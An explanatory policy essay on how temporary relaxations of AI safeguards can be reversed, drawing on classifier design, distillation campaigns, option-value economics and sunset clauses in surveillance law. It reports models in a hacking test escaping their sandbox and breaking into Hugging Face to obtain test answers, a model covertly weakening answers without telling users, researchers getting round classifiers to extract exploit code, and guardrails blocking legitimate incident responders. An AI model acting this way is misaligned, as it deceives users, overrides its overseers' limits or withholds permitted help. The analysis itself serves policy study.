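# Making temporary relaxations of AI safeguards reversible

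## What a temporary relaxation is and what it would take to reverse it

A safeguard is a limit that an AI company or a government overseeing it puts on what an AI system may do or who may use it. It can be software, a contract clause or a law. Sometimes a company or government loosens a safeguard for a while because it blocks something urgent. Suppose criminals have found a flaw in software that many hospitals run. An AI model could help the hospitals' security staff find the flaw on their own machines and check that a repair works. But the developer has set the model to refuse such requests, because an attacker would word them in much the same way. So the developer verifies the staff's identities, switches off some of the cyber safeguards for them, and plans to switch them back on in ninety days.

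That decision is a relaxation, and switching the safeguards back on is restoration. Some effects may last beyond day ninety even if the safeguards are back on, such as a working attack program that someone wrote in week three or a hospital that can no longer do its checks without the model. These effects are the residue. The hard part for the developer is carrying out its plan, especially if day ninety falls in the middle of another wave of attacks.

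A similar case occurred on 9 June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. This relaxation was less clearly limited than the one in the hospital case, because at launch Anthropic gave no date for restoring the safeguards and planned to give more organisations access.

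### What there is to loosen

A model is a computer program that takes in text or other input and produces an output. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Most users never hold the weights and instead use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. The requests go to servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and the weights stay on those servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, describes a range of arrangements, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may download.

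In structured access, a developer keeps the model's weights and lets people use the model under rules that the developer can enforce and change. *Structured access* (2022), which introduced the term, covers controlled interaction at arm's length and leaves out legal methods such as licences, though it notes that the two could work together. The separation is useful here because a developer can have the legal right to stop someone but no way of doing it, or the reverse.

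A model on the developer's own servers usually has several safeguards. The developer trains the model itself to refuse certain requests. It also runs safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and can block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company sets these classifiers. They block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which might come from a defender. They also block a band of requests that are probably innocent, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who tricks the classifier will often get only as far as this margin, and so obtain nothing very harmful. For Fable 5 the company made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch. Blocked requests go to an older, weaker model, which at launch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

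Defenders ask for relaxations largely because much of their ordinary work falls inside the margin or in the ambiguous zone next to it.

Another safeguard is the usage policy, the rules that a customer accepts along with the service. It forbids certain conduct whether or not any software would catch it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the cyber safeguards for security professionals whom the company has vetted, but the usage policy still applies in full, so extortion and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails) stay forbidden at every level of access. A developer can therefore relax one safeguard and keep the others, and which one it relaxes greatly affects what restoration later involves.

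### Four kinds of relaxation

The first kind loosens the model's refusals and the classifiers around it. Mythos 5 is an example, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the company's similar scheme for vetted defenders. Developers and outside testers also briefly switch classifiers off to see how capable a model is without them. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this when it tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's models.

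A relaxation of contract terms can leave the model's answers unchanged. By default, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later version of Mythos 5, allows an exception. Some vetted customers who were already exempt from data retention may remain exempt until Anthropic finishes a monitoring system that works on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. The exception reduces Anthropic's ability to see what those customers did. It ends only when the new system is ready, so any delay extends it.

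Governments can relax a legal duty. On 26 June 2026 the US Commerce Department let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, two weeks after export controls had led the company to switch the model off. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The defenders' access involved two relaxations, because Anthropic had also lifted the classifiers. Either Anthropic or the government could have ended that access without the other's agreement.

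The last kind of relaxation gives other people the weights themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first such release since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, OpenAI tested versions it had deliberately retrained for harm and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Testing first mattered because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, nobody can roll back all the copies once weights are public. A hosting site can take the files down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep running it or post it elsewhere.

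### Three conditions for reversal

A relaxation is reversible only if someone has the authority to end it, someone has the technical means to carry out that decision, and people can undo the relaxation's effects. A few invented cases show that some of these conditions can hold without the others.

A developer installs a model for a defence ministry on a closed network that the developer can't reach from its own servers. The contract lets the developer withdraw permission at any time, and after a year it does. By then, the ministry's analysts have learned from the model how to break into a common type of router. The developer had the right to withdraw permission, but it can't shut the model off remotely or undo what the analysts learned.

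Suppose a cloud company runs a model for a police force with the classifiers off. An engineer could turn them back on in a minute, but an emergency law requires the company to leave the service unchanged until the government declares the emergency over. The police have also already shared the model's output with a dozen other forces. The technical means exist in this case, but the other two conditions aren't met.

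The remaining combination, in which the effects can be undone but nobody is able to end the relaxation, is rarer. For example, a research team might take a model with its refusals removed to a polar station and practise on a dummy network. Everything the model has produced is on one disk, so erasing the disk would undo the effects. But the committee that gave permission has dissolved without naming a successor, and the only person who knows the administrator's password has flown home. The example is contrived, because people who contain the effects this well usually keep control of the model too. Still, a permission can easily remain in force after the committee that was supposed to end it has dissolved.

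The technical means of reversing a relaxation depend mostly on where the weights are. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes setting access to a model according to its capabilities, lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a user, or retire the model. The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out.

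A developer can quickly change how a model behaves when it runs on the developer's own servers. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. After developers and researchers protested, Anthropic soon replaced the hidden weakening, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The model would now either refuse openly or hand the request to a lesser model, and the user would be notified in both cases. Anthropic was redesigning a safeguard rather than restoring one, but a developer hosting its own model would use the same sort of control to restore a safeguard.

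Even a developer with the authority and means to restore safeguards cannot always undo what happened while they were relaxed, as an accident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed. To measure how well its models could hack, the company had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers used in its public products, relying instead on an isolated test environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and tightened its infrastructure (OpenAI, 2026). It owned the models and ran the servers, so nothing prevented it from restoring the safeguards, but another company still had to contain the break-in and reconstruct what the models had done. The relaxation may be only partly to blame, since the isolation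 also failed. But OpenAI was using the isolation in place of the safeguards, as is common when safeguards are relaxed for a test.

### Temporary and revocable are different things

The word "temporary" describes only how long a permission lasts, though people often use it to mean that a relaxation is reversible. In the hospital case, the permission may expire on day ninety while the attack program from week three continues to circulate. Conversely, an open-ended permission may be fairly easy to reverse if users never receive much that they could keep. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which Mythos 5 works in the background and the customer gets, for instance, a list of suggested patches, but can't ask the model for anything else. Ending that service would leave patches behind, which few people would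 mind.

"Revocable" refers to a right to withdraw, and the defence ministry case above shows that such a right can be worth little when nobody can enforce it. The right may also be narrower than it looks. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its verification programme "at any time in our sole discretion", but the same sentence ties this to activity that violates its policies. That clause gives Anthropic no ground to restrict a defender who has followed the policies, even if the emergency that justified the access ended long ago.

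### The crisis test

A mechanism for restoring safeguards matters most under renewed crisis pressure, when a new emergency has begun, or the old one has not ended, and officials or firms want to prolong or widen the relaxation just as it should stop. On a quiet day, most of these arrangements would probably work well enough, and the hospital developer would send an email and turn the classifiers back on. A mechanism's worth therefore depends largely on what happens under that pressure if nobody acts, who can stop it, and how much is recovered.

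If the developer has written an expiry date into the hospitals' access settings, the classifiers come back on day ninety by default, and anyone who wants more time has to ask for it. If the date exists only in a planning memo, the access continues until someone makes the unpopular decision to end it in the middle of an attack. The developer intends the same thing in both cases, but everyone is busy in a crisis, so the default may well determine whether the relaxation ends on time.

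The second question is who can override that default. If the settings include an expiry date, one has to know who could block restoration, which might be a single manager under pressure from a large customer, or only a board or a health minister with emergency powers. If there is no expiry date, one has to know who could force restoration. As for the third question, restoration almost never undoes everything. Classifiers that return on day ninety apply only to requests from then on, and they do nothing about code or knowledge that has already left the server.

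The test is hard because the people asking for an extension may be right. When Hugging Face's security team was fighting the intrusion in July, it first turned to a model from a leading US developer, but the model's guardrails got in the way. Fortune (2026) reported that the team ended up using an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. So keeping a safeguard in force during an emergency can do harm, in this case to the victims of an attack. The safeguard can also fail to serve its purpose, because users who are refused may move to a model with downloadable weights, on which no developer can restore safeguards.

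The reason for a relaxation can even grow stronger with time. Anthropic described its restricted release of Mythos-class models in April 2026 as having given defenders "a window of time" to fix vulnerabilities before similar capabilities became generally available or reached malicious actors. Once that window closes, attackers are better equipped, so defenders have a stronger case for keeping their access. Anthropic used the same August announcement to widen access, which may have been the right decision. But a relaxation with this rationale has no natural end, so it will continue unless someone decides to stop it.

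### Pressure in the other direction

Emergencies can also lead governments to tighten restrictions. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and induced it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though it did name the models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes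 the order as part of a wider shift in which a narrow circle of officials decides who may use advanced models, as a matter of national security. By then, Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Several security experts warned in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that if firms expect punishment for models that can identify vulnerabilities, they may remove abilities that defenders already rely on. Developers can also face pressure to tighten and relax safeguards at the same time. In August OpenAI delayed its Astra model after tests showed critical hacking abilities, and within days it offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of another model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

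Temporary tightening can also leave lasting changes. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the stricter classifier in place.

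## What remains after a relaxation has ended

How much anyone can undo after a relaxation ends depends on what users obtained during it. A stolen password becomes useless once its owner changes it, but a rival that has learned a company's trade secrets can't be made to forget them.

### Copied weights

The most complete thing a user can take is a copy of the weights. If a developer lent the weights to one organisation under contract, that organisation can delete its copy in minutes, though the developer may have to take its word that no backup exists. Public weights can't be recalled, and any recovery happens slowly, with nobody in charge of it, as better models come out and defenders repair the weaknesses that the old one could exploit. This helps more with some dangers than with others. A model that is good at finding flaws in the programs of 2026 may be a small worry by 2030 because companies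 patch their software, but a model that can explain how to make a poison will still be as good at it.

### Outputs that train another model

Someone without the weights can still save a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also do it without permission and acquire some of the original's abilities for far less than developing them would cost.

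The best-documented cases involve Chinese companies and American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024. In two of the agencies' examples, both from late 2025, MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2 model, and Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own models' software engineering, among other skills. The advisory isn't reliable in every detail. It describes DeepSeek using GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before OpenAI released it in August 2025.

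In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, each a request and its answer (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)). It later told US senators that Alibaba alone had made 28.8 million between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's count at over 151 million, for a period that only partly overlaps with April to June.

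| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before late February 2026 | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | before late February 2026 | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | before late February 2026 | Anthropic, February |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Anthropic, September |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Anthropic, September |
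| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Anthropic, September |

Anthropic did the counting and attribution itself, and it has a commercial interest in how Washington treats these competitors. But approximate totals are enough here. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that pace, it would have needed less than six days to match all the exchanges Anthropic had reported in February. A ninety-day relaxation open to the public would leave plenty of time for a campaign of that size.

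A relaxation limited to a small vetted group seems less exposed to such campaigns. All the campaigns that Anthropic described targeted generally available models, and Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. A developer would presumably notice if one vetted hospital began sending 3 million requests a day. A thief could still use a vetted customer's access on a smaller scale. In one of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report, an attacker used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks.

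Zhipu's attempt to distill Anthropic's Fable model is probably the most relevant case for relaxations, because a safeguard hindered the distillation. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the company tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, but it gave up after Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. A safeguard that blocks dangerous answers therefore also stops a competitor from collecting those answers as training data, and a developer that lifts it for a broad group gives up both protections.

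Once a competitor has the transcripts, the developer can do little. It can ban accounts, but when Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. MiniMax also adapted quickly when Anthropic released a new model during its campaign, redirecting nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has since made Claude summarise its reasoning before it answers, so that a student model learns less from new transcripts, but this doesn't affect the transcripts competitors already have. A model trained on those doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic found in its own research that such a model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the transcripts barely mention those subjects.

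The law offers little help so far. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. And where a model's weights are public, the developer has no accounts to ban, because anyone can distil the model on their own machines. NSA, CISA and FBI list gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models whose weights OpenAI published in 2025, among those that Moonshot distilled.

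### Knowledge, code and vulnerabilities

People can recover from some of what users learn during a relaxation, though the AI developer rarely makes the fix. If a user has found a flaw in a hospital's software, the software's maker can write a patch and the hospital can install it, which makes knowledge of the flaw much less useful. This may take days in a well-run hospital, or years if the affected machine has been forgotten.

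Attack code can also lose its value. In its September report, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that used Claude to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. A group like this keeps its existing malware after losing access, but defenders will eventually learn to detect that version, and the group will then have to rebuild it by hand or find another model. When an attack needs constant upkeep, cutting off access may therefore restore more protection than it seems to.

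The same group stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built, who supplied the parts and what the maker planned to release next. Nobody can take that knowledge back, and even if the manufacturer redesigned the product at great expense, the group would still know about the old one.

Users can also acquire something of lasting use quickly. In another of Anthropic's cases, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the dosing, all in about an hour. Closing the account afterwards would not delete the application from the customer's computer. These users all had ordinary models with the usual safeguards on, so others could presumably acquire more during a relaxation.

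### Dependence and precedent

A security team that has built a relaxed model into its daily work can, in principle, go back completely. Testing a substitute, rewriting some software and reminding people how they used to do the job is likely to take weeks or months, and longer in a big organisation, as the US military's slow removal of Claude illustrates. The developer can help, but the user has to do most of the work and would usually much prefer an extension of the relaxation. Keeping the old procedure in occasional use would probably be an effective remedy.

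Precedent is harder to undo because no one is responsible for it. The next applicant can cite the earlier relaxation, and an official who refuses has to explain why this emergency deserves less help than the last. Officials can weaken the precedent by refusing anyway, or limit it in advance by recording which facts justified the original decision. Either way, it may take years and several cases to find out whether that worked.

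There is little direct evidence of how strongly relaxations of AI safeguards act as precedents. The nearest comparison may be regulation, which governments rarely remove once it is enacted, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options*. If the same is true for AI, an exemption or restriction written into a rule during an emergency could easily remain in force after the emergency ends.

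### Why the ability to stop has value

If some residue is permanent, a decision to relax a safeguard is partly irreversible. In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out how to value such decisions. A planner who builds over a forest can't put it back, and may learn only later what it was worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty can, in important cases, lower the net benefit of an activity with environmental costs, which generally justifies some restriction on it. Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

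The reason is that waiting lets the planner use information that hasn't arrived yet. One of the original pair set out the argument in its simplest form in Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. There are two periods. Someone who develops the land in the first period is stuck with that choice in the second. Someone who preserves it learns at the start of the second period how the benefits will turn out, and then chooses. The gain from choosing after learning is the option value (also called quasi-option value):

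option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E means the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the planner learns the outcome and then picks the better choice. In the second, the planner must choose before learning anything, and picks the choice with the better average. The difference is never negative, because a planner who knows the outcome can still make the same choice as one who doesn't. It is zero if nothing new can be learned, which is why the OECD lists the opportunity to gather information as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

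### A worked example

Suppose a relaxation yields a benefit of 10 now. If it continues for a second period, it either yields another 10, with probability 0.7, or causes a loss of 40, with probability 0.3, perhaps because attackers have gained the same access. The numbers are invented and the units don't matter.

The second period is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average. If nobody can stop the relaxation, its expected value is 10 − 5 = 5. If the developer can stop it after the first period but has to decide today, it should plan to stop, and the expected value is 10. If the developer can wait to see which case it is in, and can then stop the bad one completely, the expected value is 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17. Reversibility therefore adds 12 in total. Being able to stop at all adds 5, and being able to learn first adds the other 7, which is the option value in Fisher's sense.

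The same numbers illustrate the mistake that Henry described. Suppose the relaxation can't be stopped, but the developer could wait and start it in the second period if the news is good. A developer that considers only averages sees no value in waiting, since the second period has a negative expected value, and starts immediately for an expected 5. Waiting for the news would give it an expected 0.7 × 10 = 7.

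This assumes that the news will come anyway. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considered the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and showed that the argument for holding back can then disappear. In the example, waiting would be worth 0 and going ahead would be worth 5, so the developer should go ahead. Relaxations of AI safeguards are probably a mixture of the two cases. An AI developer can learn about new attacks by reading the news, but it may not find out how defenders use a less restricted model until some of them have one.

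So far stopping has been either perfect or impossible, and in practice it is neither. Let r be the share of the second-period loss that stopping avoids. The residue is what keeps r below 1. Let c be the chance that someone actually does stop the relaxation in the bad case. The expected loss in the second period then falls from 12 to 12(1 − rc), and the relaxation is worth

17 − 12(1 − rc), which is the same as 5 + 12rc.

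With r = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the relaxation is worth 9.8. The technology can avoid four-fifths of the loss, but half the time nobody uses it, so the relaxation is worth much less than 17.

If a crisis pushes c down to 0.1, for instance because the people who could stop the relaxation are the ones asking to extend it, the value falls to 5.96, barely above the 5 of a relaxation that can't be stopped. Making the mechanism perfect, with r = 1, would raise the value only to 6.2. Getting c back to 0.5 instead would raise it to 9.8. Because r and c are multiplied, improving one achieves little while the other is close to zero. For the same reason, even a very determined regulator can do almost nothing about published weights, where r is tiny.

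Developers can easily overestimate c, the chance of stopping in the bad case. A developer that has smoothly ended ten relaxations in quiet months has learned little about c.

A relaxation that always ends after the first period loses the second-period gain in the good case, and in the bad case it still incurs the fifth of the loss that stopping can't avoid. With r = 0.8, it is worth 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 7.6. That is less than 9.8, so leaving the decision to someone's judgement is better if c is 0.5. If c is below about 0.27, the automatic ending is better, provided it stays in force through the crisis itself.

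### When refusing does the lasting harm

The safeguard is often not a safe position to return to, though everything so far has treated it as one. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the damage it prevents. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that delay often loses benefits gradually and sometimes loses the opportunity altogether. If safeguards stop a hospital from using AI to analyse a cyberattack while it is happening, the hospital may lose patient records that it can't recover by turning the safeguards off the following week.

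Suppose, in the example, that an attack is under way and the relaxation is worth 13 in the first period instead of 10. Even if nobody can ever end the relaxation, its expected value is now 8, while waiting is still worth only 7, so the developer should go ahead. This is consistent with Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument that flexibility has value, since something else may still be worth more.

A general rule against irreversible harm doesn't settle whether to renew a relaxation either. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes one such rule, which amounts to paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. But when a relaxation is up for renewal, the status quo is the relaxed system. A defender could appeal to the rule in good faith to keep the access, and a regulator could do the same to protect the world as it was before the relaxation.

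The break-in at Hugging Face in July is the obvious real case to test the objection on. Guardrails blocked the company's own investigators, who had to submit large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that ran on the company's own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials it referred to never left the company.

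It isn't clear that the refusals did irreversible harm. The team had a substitute, and the company had seen no evidence that the attacker had tampered with its public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). So the case is good evidence that safeguards can slow defenders down, but weaker evidence that the delay does irreversible harm. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) complains more generally that increasingly restrictive models hamper live incident response while attackers face no such limits.

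Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure. They would then lose less when a hosted model refuses, and so have less need for emergency relaxations. But a small hospital with nobody to run such a model couldn't follow this advice, and its case for a relaxation would be much stronger than Hugging Face's.

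## Expiry dates and renewal votes

In the worked example, an automatic ending did better than relying on someone's judgement when the chance that they would stop the relaxation in the bad case was below about 0.27. Legislatures have used automatic endings for centuries, usually through sunset clauses, which end a law or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in whether they end by default. A legislature can extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one, so either kind can be brief or long-lasting. But the default matters a great deal because passing any legislation takes so much effort.

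The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in the *Federalist Papers*, arguing that legislators would have to vote openly on keeping an army at least every two years, which would give the opposition a regular chance to alert the public. In the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued for an end date on a tax law because, without one, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

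Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, makes much the same argument about modern security powers. A president will usually veto a bill that takes power away from the presidency, so Congress typically needs two-thirds of both houses to repeal a permanent power. To end an expiring one, opponents only have to stop the renewal. That takes half the votes in one house, or 41 senators if they filibuster, because ending a Senate debate takes 60 votes. Expiry also helps members who want to keep a power but narrow it, because they can put the new limit in the renewal bill, and the president can't veto the limit without also vetoing the renewal.

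### What happens if nobody acts

People call several different arrangements temporary, and inaction leads to different results in each.

| Arrangement | In the hospital case | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Access ends on day ninety | The relaxation ends |
| End tied to a condition | Access ends once the hospitals have repaired the flaw | The relaxation continues until someone confirms the repair |
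| Review without expiry | A committee must look at the access on day ninety | The relaxation continues |
| Delayed start of a new rule | A new law against such access starts ninety days late | The rule starts on the later date |

Ending a relaxation when a condition is met can fit its purpose better than ending it on a set date. If a hospital is given access until repairs are finished, for example, nobody knows in advance how long the repairs will take. But someone has to decide when the condition is met, and that person may benefit from waiting. The hospital has little reason to report that the repairs are finished if it wants to keep its access. Also setting a latest possible end date limits this problem.

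A duty to review is weaker than an expiry date. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each house of Congress to meet every six months during a national emergency to consider a vote on ending it. Neither house held such a vote until 2019. An emergency continues whether or not Congress reviews it, so members lose nothing by skipping the review.

A rule with a delayed start comes into force if nobody acts, which offers some protection. But politicians would probably find it easier to delay the rule again than to repeal a working one, because the delayed rule has no track record, nobody relies on it yet, and many firms won't have spent anything on compliance.

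### Powers that Congress let lapse

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act widened the government's surveillance powers, and about half of its powers were set to expire at the end of 2005. According to Gersen, Congress fought hard over the renewal, extended the powers briefly and then renewed most of them in March 2006. It made nearly all of these permanent. One that kept an expiry date was Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret.

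In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The power expired on 1 June 2015. The next day Congress restored it in the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned the bulk collection. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* gives the deadline much of the credit for the ban, since the leaks were two years old by then and Congress might otherwise have left the programme alone. That seems plausible, although a federal appeals court had ruled the programme unlawful a few weeks earlier.

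Section 215 expired again on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, President Trump threatened a veto, and the two houses never agreed on a final text. The FBI could still use the power in investigations that had begun before the deadline, so it lost the power only gradually. The lapse came in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, and this different kind of emergency may even have helped the power expire by taking up time that Congress needed to reach a compromise.

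The most recent case, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, concerns a much bigger programme. It let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target, and they also picked up messages from Americans who wrote to those foreigners. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The last renewal came with 56 changes to the law, so the deadline led to amendments, but it is less clear how much they achieved. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the figures since the 2024 renewal show.

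The 2024 renewal of Section 702 lasted two years. In April 2026 members of both parties insisted that the FBI be required to get a warrant before looking at Americans' information, and Congress agreed on only ten more days (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). A second short extension ran to 12 June. On 5 June seven Republican senators joined Democrats to defeat a procedural motion on extending Section 702 further (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House then failed to pass another short extension on 11 June and left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Section 702 expired the next day.

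This was Section 702's first lapse since 2008, and privacy was only part of the reason. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the collapse in Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, as short-term head of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The privacy advocates blamed Republican leaders for the impasse. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) argued that the leaders had caused it by refusing votes on reforms. Whichever explanation is right, the expiry date let a group that could never have repealed Section 702 end it by blocking its renewal.

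Congress let Section 702 expire in the same year as a war with Iran, even though, according to government figures reported by Michigan Public (2026), over 60% of the president's daily briefing depends on it. On its face, this is strong evidence that an expiry date can work under pressure.

But the collection didn't stop. The law keeps any existing authorisation in force until it expires, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. Phone and internet companies must still comply with the directives they have received, and they remain protected from lawsuits. After that date, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target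 is a foreign power or its agent.

Members of Congress knew this when they voted. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* had rebutted the claim that surveillance would "go dark" on 12 June before that deadline arrived. This probably made it easier for opponents to vote no, because nobody could blame them if the agencies missed an attack the following week. Opposing renewal will be harder in March 2027 if Section 702 is still lapsed then.

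Supporters of the lapsed surveillance power have been trying to keep the lapse from becoming permanent. A week before it lapsed, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. In November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress took over. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Members who would have rejected the renewal on its own would then have to vote against the whole defence bill to stop it.

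A developer could copy the run-off period without noticing that it can prolong a relaxation. If the developer ends a relaxation on day ninety but lets existing customers keep their access until their annual contracts run out, it would meet its deadline, but most of the relaxed use could continue for months.

### Powers that kept being renewed

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later the UK Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which allowed the police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and was due to expire after six months. Parliament kept renewing it and passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, all with "Temporary Provisions" in the title, until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it. The conflict in Northern Ireland continued for most of that time, so ministers seeking renewal could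 truthfully say that the emergency wasn't over.

Later British renewals attracted little attention. Part of a 2001 act allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. When the House of Lords debated renewing this power in 2003, only four Lords spoke, including the minister asking for the renewal, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. In 2006 only 13 MPs attended the first renewal debate on control orders, the restrictions that had replaced detention. Parliamentary procedure often limits these debates to an hour and a half. The detention power ended in 2005, but only after the country's highest court had ruled that it breached human rights.

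The US National Emergencies Act makes renewal even easier. As well as requiring the six-monthly reviews, it ends each emergency after a year unless the president publishes a notice and informs Congress. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and his successors have renewed it for more than four decades. Emergencies formally end by default, but in practice the president both uses the powers and decides whether to renew them, and has to do almost nothing to keep them.

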